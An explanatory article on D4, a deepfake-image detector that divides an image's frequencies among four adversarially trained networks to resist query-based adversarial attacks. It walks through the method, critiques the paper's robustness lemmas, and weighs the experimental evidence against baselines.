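# D4: detecting diffusion-generated deepfakes with disjoint ensembles, by Somesh Jha and co-authors

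## Deepfake detectors and images altered to fool them

D4, short for Disjoint Diffusion Deepfake Detection, is a program that labels images as real or AI-generated. Its designers wanted it to keep working when a forger alters a fake, usually too slightly for anyone to notice, so that a detector will label it real. Ashish Hooda and Neal Mangaokar, who contributed equally, and four co-authors presented the method in *D4* at the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV) in January 2024. Hooda, Kassem Fawaz and Somesh Jha worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Mangaokar, Ryan Feng and Atul Prakash at the University of Michigan. Jha, a professor of computer science, lists adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them, as a current interest.

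D4 deals only with still images that a neural network generates from scratch, although the word "deepfake" often also covers edited video and swapped faces. The paper names fake social media profiles, pornography, political propaganda and election manipulation as misuses of these images.

### How generators make images, and the traces they leave

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

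Diffusion models, which had overtaken GANs in image quality by the time of D4, learn to remove noise. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, set out the standard recipe. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$ in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

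The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so the last $x_t$ is almost pure noise. A network takes $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise $\varepsilon$. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated and true noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Latent diffusion models (LDMs), the family behind Stable Diffusion, run this process on a compressed version of the image, and a separate network expands the result into pixels.

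Images from either kind of generator can look flawless and still carry statistical traces. Many detectors look for these in the frequencies of an image, which they obtain with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the same transform that JPEG compression uses. The DCT rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For an image of $M$ by $N$ pixels, where $p(i,j)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the strength of one pattern is

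$$S(u,v) = c_u\,c_v \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} p(i,j)\,\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{2M}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)v}{2N}$$

where $u$ and $v$ set how fast the pattern oscillates in each direction and $c_u$ and $c_v$ are fixed scaling factors. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as a clear sky; high ones carry edges and fine texture. The transform is reversible, so it loses nothing. In photographs the strengths fall off steadily towards the high frequencies.

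In GAN images they do not fall off so cleanly. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, averaged the DCTs of 10,000 images per generator and found a grid-like pattern that real photographs lack, which they attributed to upsampling. A GAN starts from a short list of numbers and repeatedly enlarges it into a full image. Each enlargement fills in missing values by some rule, which leaves a periodic mark. To check this, they trained three versions of StyleGAN, each with a different filling rule. Smoother rules left a fainter grid, and the accuracy of a linear classifier working on the DCT fell from 98% with the crudest rule to 84% with the smoothest. On StyleGAN's larger face images, which require more enlargements, the same sort of classifier separated real from fake with 100% accuracy using the DCT and 76% using raw pixels.

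Diffusion models also upsample, but Ricker and colleagues found almost no grid in four of the five they examined. They did find a shortage of high frequencies. A diffusion model produces fine detail in its last few denoising steps, and they suggest the shortage arises because the usual training objective gives those steps less weight than the theory would. The best of the older detectors, which were trained mainly on GAN images, caught only about a quarter of the diffusion images at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of real images as fake. Retraining on diffusion images brought detection close to perfect, so these images do contain traces that a detector can learn.

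LDM was the only diffusion model with a clearly visible grid, possibly because the network that performs its final expansion into pixels was trained in the style of a GAN. Researchers still disagree about where the traces come from, with some pointing to upsampling and others to the discriminator. *DiffusionFace* (2024), a dataset of faces from diffusion models, shows a similar split, with noticeable artifacts in LDM images and high-frequency deviations in DDIM and PNDM images. The D4 experiments use these three diffusion models, and their main results come from LDM, the one whose spectrum looks most like a GAN's.

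### Tiny changes that defeat a detector

Good scores on unaltered images are weak evidence that a detector will catch images altered to fool it. A 17-year-old student invented a candidate for the US Congress, Andrew Walz, and gave him a Twitter account with a portrait generated by StyleGAN2. Twitter verified the account. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) ran the portrait through a leading detector, which rated it 87% fake. After they made a change invisible to the eye, the same detector rated it 99% real.

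An image altered this way is an adversarial example or, where the image is a deepfake, an adversarial deepfake. Finding one is an optimisation problem. If $f(x)$ is the detector's "fake" score for an image $x$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Two common measures of the change are the $\ell_2$ norm, which gives its total size over the whole image, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which gives the largest change to any single value. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to lower the score, and follow it step by step.

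Carlini and Farid mainly attacked a detector by Wang and colleagues, which D4 later used for comparison under the name CNNDet. It had been trained on images from a single GAN, but it recognised images from ten others and still worked on blurred and JPEG-compressed images. Carlini and Farid changed pixel values by at most one step out of 255. Half of the fakes passed as real when they altered 1% of the pixels, and about 90% did when they altered 4%. Reducing an ordinary object classifier of the same architecture to random guessing takes a distortion more than 16 times larger than was needed to fool this detector.

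The frequency-based detector did no better. Altering half the pixels by a single step cut its detection rate on images from ProGAN, another GAN, from 99% to 0%. Frank and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their paper. Using frequencies instead of pixels makes the traces easier to find, but that alone does not make it hard for an attacker to hide them.

It is less clear why such detectors are so much more fragile than object classifiers. Carlini and Farid noticed that the average successful change to the Wang detector's input lined up with the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but did not confirm, that a compression artifact in the training data was partly responsible.

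Carlini and Farid also doubted that a real forger would always bother to alter an image this way. The student could have used any plausible portrait. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, uploading ten different ones will on average get one through, and making the detector robust to small changes doesn't prevent this. They also reasoned that if an attack limited to invisible changes works this easily, attacks with looser limits should be easier still. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that subsequent work extended the finding to newer detectors, and adds that robustness still gets little study relative to the number of new detection methods.

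### What the attacker knows

The gradient calculation above is a white-box attack because the attacker knows the detector's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, as D4 uses the term, the attacker can only submit images to the detector and see its answers, so they have to find a successful change by trial and error.

Hooda and colleagues aim to defend only against black-box attackers, because Intel, Deepware, Reality Defender and Sensity AI offer their detectors as web services or through programming interfaces, without giving users access to the network itself. Hooda and colleagues add that white-box defence is an open problem for every kind of image recognition, and leave it to future work.

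Hiding a detector's weights protects it less than one might expect. Carlini and Farid ran a black-box attack on the Wang detector without querying it. They trained their own stand-in detector, which was smaller and worse, with an AUC of 0.85 (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). They altered fakes until the stand-in failed, then gave the same images to the Wang detector, whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22. A forger who has read the D4 paper could try the same attack with a home-made copy of D4. A defence that withstands repeated queries might or might not withstand this attack.

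### Why the usual defences disappointed

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, the defender attacks the current network, finds the worst change to each image within the budget, and trains the network on the altered image with its correct label. In symbols, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

where $L$ measures the network's error and $y$ is the true label. Carlini and Farid expected little from this for deepfakes. Adversarial training gives only limited robustness on ordinary image recognition, and they considered detecting fakes the harder problem, though they did not run the experiment. Hooda and colleagues did, and their results bear the expectation out. They adversarially trained a single detector that sees all frequencies and tried six black-box attacks on it, and the most effective of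 these got 93% of its deepfakes labelled real. Three of the others succeeded no more than 11% of the time, but a defender cannot choose which attack a forger will use.

The other common defence is an ensemble, in which several networks vote, in the hope that a change that fools one will not fool the rest. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this idea on three combined defences for ordinary image classifiers. Two used parts that their designers had chosen to make up for each other's weaknesses, and the third joined three independent detectors of altered images. All three defences failed, and fooling the three joined detectors took hardly more distortion than fooling the strongest of them alone. The result shows that adding networks does not guarantee a stronger defence. However, He and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence, so the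 result does not directly show what an attacker limited to queries could do.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that slightly altered images can fool a network because ordinary training rewards it for using any pattern that helps predict the label. Some of these patterns are fragile, meaning they predict well on untouched images but a tiny change can reverse them. To show that fragile patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images very slightly so that a standard classifier mistook each for another class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. But a new network trained on it did well on normal test images with their correct labels, which it could only have done by learning the fragile patterns.

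Because these patterns belong to the data, two networks trained separately on the same kind of images will probably both learn them, and then one change defeats both. EnsembleDet and ARDD, two earlier ensembles for detecting deepfakes, mix network architectures to avoid this, on the theory that different architectures learn different patterns. But every network still receives the whole image, so nothing prevents them from learning the same ones. Hooda and colleagues instead give each network a share of the image's frequencies that no other network receives.

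## How D4 divides an image among four networks, and what the proof shows

A network that receives a quarter of an image's frequencies can detect fakes only if that quarter contains enough traces of generation. To test this, Hooda and colleagues trained the small convolutional network that Frank and colleagues had used on random subsets of the frequencies, then on random subsets of the pixels. It still detected fakes well with only about 6% of the frequencies, but not with the same share of the pixels.

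This fits how the DCT works, since every frequency value depends on all the pixels. Two earlier versions of the paper, both from 2022 and mainly about GAN images, give figures for the difference. In the October version, which called the method D3, Hooda and colleagues measured an AUC of 99.95% for four networks that split the frequencies and 93.83% for four that split the pixels. A single network with all the frequencies reached 99.99%. In the first version, even eight networks with 12.5% of the frequencies each scored over 99% together.

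D4 performed less well on diffusion images. On unaltered LDM images, the published four-network version has an average precision of 93%, compared with 98% for a single network given the full input. The method also depends on this kind of redundancy. Hooda and colleagues suspect that some audio tasks have it, such as detecting fake speech, but they know of no equivalent for the standard object-recognition datasets CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

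### From an image to a vote

Before training the four networks, Hooda and colleagues score how fragile each frequency is. They run the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small $\ell_2$ change that flips a detector's label, for 1,000 steps on each deepfake $x$. If $\delta^x$ is the change it finds, the saliency of frequency $i$ is

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\nabla f(x+\delta^x)_i \cdot \delta^x_i\right]$$

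The first factor is how strongly the detector responds to frequency $i$ at the altered image, the second is how much the attack changed that frequency, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over deepfakes. A frequency scores high if the attack changed it a lot and the detector responds strongly to it.

D4 then ranks the frequencies by saliency and assigns them to the four networks in turn. The first network gets ranks 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second gets 2, 6, 10 and so on. This is meant to spread the fragile frequencies evenly, because an attacker could concentrate on any network that had more than its share. It also gives each network a roughly even mix of low and high frequencies.

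When Hooda and colleagues mapped the scores for D3, the robust frequencies were largely those that form the GAN grid pattern. A poorly chosen split could therefore give one network most of these frequencies and leave the others with fragile ones. The ranking may not be needed to prevent this, however. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size D4 uses, has about 150,000 frequency values across its three colour channels, so a random split would also come out nearly even. On unaltered images, D3 did practically as well with a random split (99.93%) as with the ranked one (99.95%).

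To classify an image, D4 computes its DCT and makes four copies of the result, one for each network. In each copy, it sets to zero every frequency that belongs to another network. With two networks and a frequency list $[f_1; f_2]$, the first receives $[f_1; 0]$ and the second $[0; f_2]$. Each copy keeps its full size, so an ordinary image-recognition network can process it. D4 uses four ResNet50s, a standard 50-layer design, and combines their outputs by voting.

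D4 adversarially trains each ResNet50 separately, against a 50-step gradient attack. One pass through the training data takes about 18 minutes per network on four graphics cards, and the networks can train in parallel. Classifying an image takes 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.6 for a single network. Some earlier defences, which try to clean the image before classifying it, need up to 30 minutes. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) also uses frequencies to make detectors more robust, adding DCT statistics to existing detectors without adversarial training.

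### Why the gradients are perpendicular

A change that fools one network tends to fool another if their gradients point the same way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) therefore adds a training penalty that pushes the gradients of an ensemble's networks apart. D4 doesn't need this penalty because its networks' gradients are perpendicular by construction.

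Write the DCT as a matrix $T$ with one row per frequency, so that $Tx$ lists the frequencies of the image $x$. Let $T_i$ be the same matrix with every row set to zero except those of network $i$. The network's loss, the measure of its error that an attacker wants to raise, depends on the image only through $T_i x$. If $u_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $T_i x$, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the image as $g_i = T_i^\top u_i$. For two different networks,

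$$g_i^\top g_j = u_i^\top\, T_i T_j^\top\, u_j = 0$$

The product $T_i T_j^\top$ is zero because the rows of the DCT are perpendicular to one another and the two networks share no rows.

So the most efficient small change against one network has, to a first approximation, no effect on the others. An attacker can still fool several networks by adding together one change for each. These changes are perpendicular, so their $\ell_2$ sizes combine by the Pythagorean theorem. If four networks each take a change of the same size to fool, fooling all four takes a change twice that size.

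### Counting the attacker's directions

Hooda and colleagues turn this into a statement about how much room an attacker has. They build on Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, who count the mutually perpendicular changes $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that each stay within the budget $\epsilon$ and each raise the loss by at least $\gamma$, the amount needed to cause an error. The largest possible $k$ is the adversarial dimension. Tramèr and colleagues assume that the loss rises in a straight line, so that a change $r$ raises it by $g^\top r$. For an $\ell_2$ budget and an input with $d$ values, this gives

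$$k = \min\left(d,\ \left\lfloor \frac{\epsilon^2\,\|g\|_2^2}{\gamma^2} \right\rfloor\right)$$

This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the squares of the gradient's projections onto any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most $\|g\|_2^2$. Each successful direction accounts for at least $\gamma^2/\epsilon^2$ of this total. The number of successful directions is largest when they all make the same angle with the gradient. With $\epsilon = 1$, $\|g\|_2 = 10$ and $\gamma = 2$, each direction accounts for 4 out of 100, so the maximum is 25.

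Tramèr and colleagues tested two simple networks trained to read handwritten digits. They found an average of 44 such directions that fooled the first network, and about 25 of those also fooled the second. An ensemble is useful to the extent that it reduces the number of directions that fool more than one of its networks.

Lemma 3.1 in the D4 paper extends the count to $n$ networks with disjoint inputs. Under at-least-one voting, the ensemble labels an image fake if any network does, so a deepfake has to fool all of them. Hooda and colleagues give the number of directions that do so as

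$$k = \min\left(d,\ \left\lfloor \epsilon^2\cdot\frac{\|g_1\|_2^2 + \dots + \|g_n\|_2^2}{(\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_n)^2} \right\rfloor\right)$$

The proof averages the $n$ gradients and applies the single-network formula to the average. Because the gradients are perpendicular, the squared length of their sum equals the sum of their squared lengths. For four networks with the numbers above, the formula gives $400/8^2 = 6.25$, which means 6 directions instead of 25. In general, using $n$ equal networks divides the count by $n$.

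The equals sign is correct for networks that are alike, but not in general. Suppose two networks have gradients of length 10 and 1, again with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$. The formula gives $101/16$, so 6 directions, but the true count is zero because no change within the budget can raise the second network's loss by more than 1. The proof establishes only an upper bound. This mistake doesn't hurt D4, since the attacker has fewer directions than the formula allows, and D4 divides the frequencies in a way that is meant to make the networks alike.

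### Four networks against one large one

The factor of $n$ comes from comparing the ensemble with one of its own members, but a defender would want to compare the ensemble with a single detector that sees every frequency.

Suppose a single full-spectrum detector adds up the scores of the four networks. Its gradient is the sum of four perpendicular gradients of length 10, so it has length 20. To fool it, an attacker has to raise the total loss by $4 \times 2 = 8$. The single-network formula then gives $20^2/8^2 = 6.25$, or 6 directions, the same number as for the ensemble. Lemma 3.1 therefore shows that the ensemble improves on any one of its members, but not that it improves on a single full-spectrum detector.

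The vote still blocks some changes that would fool the sum. A change of length 1 along the first network's gradient raises that network's loss by 10, more than the 8 needed to fool the sum, but the other three networks would still label the image fake. The adversarial dimension doesn't reflect this difference. A drawback of at-least-one voting is that one mistaken network is enough to label a real photograph fake.

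D4 can have a lower adversarial dimension than a full-spectrum detector trained in the ordinary way only if its individual networks are more robust than the lemma requires, and whether they are has to be measured.

### The voting rule matters

Lemma 3.1 also covers majority voting, in which Hooda and colleagues label an image fake if at least half of the networks do. With four networks, two "fake" votes are enough, so an attacker has to fool three. The lemma's bound, however, is on the number of changes that fool two, which is no more than $200/4^2$, or 12, in the example above.

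An attacker can find 24 perpendicular changes that each fool three of the four networks. Within each network's frequencies, the attacker chooses six perpendicular axes so that the gradient has an equal component, $10/\sqrt{6} \approx 4.08$, along each. The attacker then takes the first axis of every network and moves by ½ along all four, in the direction that raises the loss for three networks and in the opposite direction for the fourth. This change has length 1 and raises three of the losses by 2.04, which is enough to fool those networks. There are four such changes, one for each network that could be left unfooled, and they are perpendicular to one another. The other five sets of axes supply 20 more. An attacker can find 25 changes against a single network, so majority voting barely reduces the count in this example.

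The lemma is wrong because it fixes in advance which networks the attacker targets, when different changes to an image can target different networks. This matters because the published paper does not name the voting rule behind its four-network tests. In D3, Hooda and colleagues averaged the networks' outputs, and neither of the paper's lemmas covers averaging. Averaging is closer to the summed detector above, since an attacker can bring the average below the threshold without fooling every network.

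### The lemma for the largest single change

Lemma 3.2 makes a stronger claim for $\ell_\infty$ budgets, which limit the largest change to any single value. It extends a result by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, who worked out the count for one network using Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of $+1$s and $-1$s with perpendicular rows. For at-least-one voting, Hooda and colleagues give

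$$k = \min\left(d,\ \left\lfloor \min_{j} \frac{\epsilon^2\,\|g_j\|_1^2}{n^2\,\gamma_j^2} \right\rfloor\right)$$

where $\|g_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. The $n^2$ would mean that four networks cut the count by a factor of 16.

A small example contradicts this. Let there be eight frequencies and two networks, with

$$g_1 = (1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0), \qquad g_2 = (0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1)$$

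and let $\epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$ for both. The formula gives $16/(4 \times 4) = 1$ direction. Now take $h = (-1,1,1,1)$ and write it twice to get the change $(h,h)$. No entry exceeds 1 in size, and the change raises each network's loss by $-1+1+1+1 = 2$, so it fools both. Moving the $-1$ to each of the other three positions gives three more changes that work equally well. Any two of the four are perpendicular, so there are at least four directions where the formula allows one.

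The lemma fails because an $\ell_\infty$ budget applies to each frequency separately, so the attacker can change every frequency by the full $\epsilon$. An $\ell_2$ budget is a total, so whatever the attacker uses on one network's frequencies is unavailable for another's. Within its own four frequencies, either network alone allows four directions. The pair also allows four, so adding the second network does not restrict the attacker further. If we also count changes to the frequencies a network does not receive, one network allows eight directions and the pair allows four, which is a reduction by a factor of $n$ at best.

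The error is in the last line of the proof, where Hooda and colleagues give the average rise in each network's loss as $\epsilon\|g_j\|_1/(n\sqrt{k})$. The single-network result in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* has no $n$ in the denominator, and the proof adds it without explanation. In the example, that line would give a rise of 1, but the actual rise is 2. The proof also assumes that the networks' gradients do not overlap. This is true of D4's networks in frequencies but not in pixels, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget for images normally limits the pixels. The six query attacks in the published experiments use an $\ell_2$ budget, so their results do not depend on this lemma.

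### Whether the individual networks are sturdier

The earlier versions of the paper contain the most direct evidence on this. In D3, Hooda and colleagues found that networks with 50% or 25% of the frequencies withstood attacks better than the full-spectrum network, but networks with 12.5% did not. The first version shows the same pattern for single networks attacked by someone who knows their weights. The table gives the share of attacked images that each network still classified correctly.

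| Frequencies the network sees | 100-step attack, changes up to 2/255 | 500-step attack, changes up to 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Half | 96.6% | 0.2% |
| A quarter | 61.7% | 0.0% |
| An eighth | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Giving a network fewer frequencies helps a lot against the shorter attack, up to a point. The longer attack removes this advantage, even though it can change each value only half as much. Part of the apparent robustness was probably due to the shorter attack missing changes that would have worked.

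The first version also estimates the adversarial dimension directly, for an $\ell_\infty$ budget. For 1,000 correctly classified images, Hooda and colleagues averaged the networks' gradients, used Hadamard matrices to build up to 100 perpendicular changes aligned with the average, and counted how many fooled the ensemble. The mean was 5 for the full-spectrum baseline, and 2, 0.5 and 0.006 for ensembles of two, four and eight networks. (The paper's summary gives 26 for the baseline.) For D3 they repeated the test on single networks. Networks given 50% or 25% of the frequencies had many adversarial directions on fewer images than the full-spectrum network did. Unlike Lemma 3.1, these measurements compare D4's design with a detector that uses the full spectrum, and the results favour D4.

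But a low count is weak evidence of safety. The estimate tries only single straight steps based on the gradient at the original image, while real attacks adjust their direction after each step. The ensemble of eight had an estimated count of 0.006 directions, yet it classified only 1.2% of images correctly under a 500-step attack adapted to ensembles. That attack could change each value by only 1/255, compared with the 12/255 allowed in the estimate.

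The evidence for the robustness of the individual published ResNet50s is only indirect. Their saliency scores are lower and more tightly bunched than those of the full-spectrum detector, which Hooda and colleagues interpret as a sign of more robust features. But saliency scores also depend on the overall scale of a network's gradient, so they are hard to compare across networks. The published experiments compare how often attacks succeed against the whole ensemble and against a full-spectrum ResNet50 with the same adversarial training. They do not attack any of the four ResNet50s on its own.

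## Tests against attackers who query the detector and attackers who know it

In the main experiment on the published D4, the attacker sees only the detector's answers. Hooda and colleagues trained D4 on 39,000 photographs of bedrooms and 39,000 bedroom images generated by LDM. They then tried to make it classify 100 generated bedroom images as real, using six standard attacks in turn.

The attacks need only the detector's label, real or fake. Broadly, each one finds an altered image that the detector labels real, then uses further queries to bring that image closer to the original deepfake. HSJA and QEBA estimate the gradient from the detector's labels. The paper classifies SurFree, Triangle, Boundary and SignOPT as random searches.

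Each attack may make 50,000 queries per image, which would cost about $50 to $75 at the prices of a commercial image-recognition service. The altered image must stay within an $\ell_2$ distance of 10 from the original. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if pixels run from 0 to 1, this limit allows an average change of about $10/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.026$ per value, or 6.6 levels out of 255. The limit is looser than the one-level change Carlini and Farid allowed themselves, but their main attacks used the detector's weights.

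### Results against query attacks

This test compares D4 with four other detectors. EnsembleDet and ARDD, the two mixed-architecture ensembles, each have three networks and work on pixels. Dutta, Pandey and Bilgaiyan (2021) designed EnsembleDet for images altered by two basic gradient attacks, not for long query attacks. ARDD-AT replaces ARDD's architectures and adds adversarial training on deepfakes. The fourth detector is the adversarially trained full-spectrum ResNet50.

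The first row of the table gives average precision (AP) on unaltered images. The other rows give each attack's success rate (ASR), the share of attacked deepfakes that the detector labels as real.

| Test | D4, four networks | Full-spectrum | ARDD-AT | ARDD | EnsembleDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (AP) | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SurFree | 28% | 93% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Boundary | 8% | 6% | 19% | 90% | 100% |
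| SignOPT | 8% | 10% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| HSJA | 3% | 11% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| QEBA | 2% | 53% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Triangle | 0% | 51% | 18% | 99% | 77% |

For every competing detector, at least one attack succeeds more than 90% of the time, while no attack succeeds against D4 more than 28% of the time. The tradeoff is that D4's average precision on unaltered images is 5 to 7 points lower. The SurFree attack typically needs fewer than 20,000 queries to fool the competitors on over 80% of images, but after 50,000 queries it fools D4 on at most 28%.

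With only 100 images, a measured rate of 28% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 20% to 37%. The gap between 28% and 93% is much too large to be due to chance, but the full-spectrum detector's small lead against Boundary, 6% to 8%, could easily be due to chance.

A 28% success rate is still useful to a forger who doesn't care which image gets through. They would need three or four attempts on average, costing about $180 to $270 in total if each attempt uses all its queries. Switching between attacks might help too. If all six attacks used the same 100 images, at least one attack succeeded on between 28% and 49% of them, depending on how much the successes overlap. A detection service could watch for long runs of near-identical queries, but the six researchers behind D4 have shown in other work that attackers can get around such monitoring.

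The full-spectrum column also shows that a low ASR can depend heavily on the choice of attack. HSJA fooled that detector on 11% of images and SurFree on 93%, so most of the images where HSJA failed could have been changed within the budget to fool the detector. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that miss such changes as a common reason weak defences look strong. It proposes modifying the network slightly so that every image is certain to have a successful change, then checking whether the attack finds it. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this check. Hooda and colleagues did not run a similar check, although using six attacks gives some protection against relying on a weak one.

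Jha and co-authors repeated the experiment with versions of D4 trained on bedroom images from DDIM and PNDM, the two other diffusion models. The highest attack success rate against D4 was 15% for DDIM and 0% for PNDM, whereas the best attack on the full-spectrum detector succeeded at least 99% of the time for each. The 0% result, with no successes in 100 attempts, is compatible with a true rate of up to 3% or 4%.

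The paper does not report how many real photographs D4 wrongly flags at the cut-off used in the attacks, which makes all these results harder to interpret. ASR depends heavily on the score a detector uses as the cut-off between real and fake, and a useless detector that labelled every image fake would have an ASR of 0%. AP does not depend on the cut-off, because it measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, but the paper gives no AP for these versions on the DDIM and PNDM bedrooms. Some of D4's advantage could therefore come from a greater tendency to label images fake.

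D4 also differs from the full-spectrum detector in two ways, since it splits the frequencies and uses four networks instead of one. A fairer comparison would use four adversarially trained ResNet50s that all receive the full spectrum, but the published tests do not include one. ARDD-AT comes closest, with three adversarially trained networks that share their input, and attacks on it succeeded up to 97% of the time. But it uses pixels and mixes architectures, and mixing architectures matters a great deal.

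### Disjoint frequencies are not enough

Hooda and colleagues also varied the number and type of networks. Four VGG16s, an older architecture, held ASR to 35% with an AP of 91%. Three ResNet50s held it to 33%. Replacing two of the ResNet50s with a VGG16 and an InceptionV3, still on disjoint frequencies, raised ASR to 99%.

The split makes the gradients in the mixed ensemble perpendicular too, whatever the architecture, so perpendicular gradients can't be the whole reason D4 works.

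Hooda and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that they computed the saliency ranking with a ResNet50, and a frequency that is fragile for a ResNet50 may not be fragile for the other architectures, so the split would no longer divide the fragile frequencies evenly. This seems unlikely to account for such a large jump, because a ranking unrelated to which frequencies are fragile for VGG16 would amount to a random split, which would still be nearly even.

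The paper's other explanation is that, according to its lemmas, D4 is most robust when its networks are nearly identical. How well this explains the result depends on the voting rule, which the paper doesn't state. If two "fake" votes out of three are needed, an attacker can ignore the strongest network and fool the other two. If the ensemble averages its outputs, one badly fooled network can lower the average enough to fool the whole ensemble. But if a single "fake" vote is enough, a weak network cannot make the ensemble easier to fool than its strongest member. In that case, the 99% would mean that the ResNet50 in the mixed ensemble was fooled almost every time, and that the three matched ResNet50s did better only because the attacker had to spread the budget over all of them.

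Attacking the three networks of the mixed ensemble one at a time would show which of these happened. It would also show whether InceptionV3 was simply a weak member, since the paper gives no results for a D4 built entirely from that architecture.

The result is surprising given how attacks usually transfer between detectors. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, attacks prepared on one of seven detectors transferred mostly to others from the same family of architectures, which suggests that mixing families should make an ensemble harder to fool. EnsembleDet and ARDD rely on the same assumption, and they also did badly.

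### Attackers who know the network

The published paper contains no white-box tests, but both 2022 versions do, using GAN images and much smaller networks than D4's ResNet50s. They report adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked images that the detector still classifies correctly.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) measured an adversarial accuracy of 88% for an ensemble of four networks in the first version of the paper, *Towards Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection*. A gradient attack that balanced its effort better among the four networks cut this to 27%. When the networks' gradients are perpendicular, a step that fools one network further does nothing to the rest, so an attack that keeps taking the easiest step can waste its budget on networks it has already fooled. The 88% therefore came more from a flaw in the first attack than from the strength of the detector.

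Hooda and colleagues tested D3, the second version, with AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines several gradient attacks with Square, an attack that uses only queries. With changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, D3 classified 100% of the images correctly. When they ran one gradient attack for longer, D3's accuracy fell from 100% after 50 steps to 92% after 500 and 61% after 1,000. The baselines' accuracy was at or near 0%.

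Those baselines included ensembles of four networks that all received the full spectrum, with extra training to make the networks differ. One used Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty, which pushes the networks' gradients apart. Of the comparisons in any version of the paper, this is the closest to the control missing from the published tests, and the ensemble that split the spectrum did better.

D3's robustness depends on the images. The next table gives adversarial accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack for images from two more GANs. StarGAN changes features such as hair in photographs of faces, and BigGAN generates animals and objects. The full-spectrum detector in this table is a single small network with adversarial training.

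| Largest change per value | StarGAN: D3 | StarGAN: full-spectrum | BigGAN: D3 | BigGAN: full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 100.0% | 14.6% | 91.0% | 16.2% |
| 4/255 | 99.6% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 14.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 14.4% |
| 16/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 14.4% |

On StarGAN images, D3 is near-perfect at a budget of 4/255 but useless at 8/255. On BigGAN images, its performance declines gradually as the budget grows. These attacks ran for only 50 steps, so longer ones would probably lower D3's figures further.

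The $\ell_2$ results can be roughly compared with the published query tests. D3 works on images of 128 by 128 pixels, where a budget of 5 allows an average change of about 5.8 levels per value, slightly less than the 6.6 levels in the D4 experiments (again assuming pixels run from 0 to 1). With that budget, the 50-step attack reduced D3's accuracy to 0.1% on StarGAN images and 70.5% on BigGAN images. Neither figure applies directly to the ResNet50s, but D4's low ASRs against query attacks are no reason to expect it to withstand an attacker who has its weights.

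### Whether the defence only hides its gradients

A detector can survive gradient attacks for a bad reason: changes that would fool it exist, but its gradients do not lead the attacker to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. With attacks designed to get around it, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. They list five warning signs:

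- Single-step attacks do better than attacks that take many steps.
- Query attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds successful changes where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

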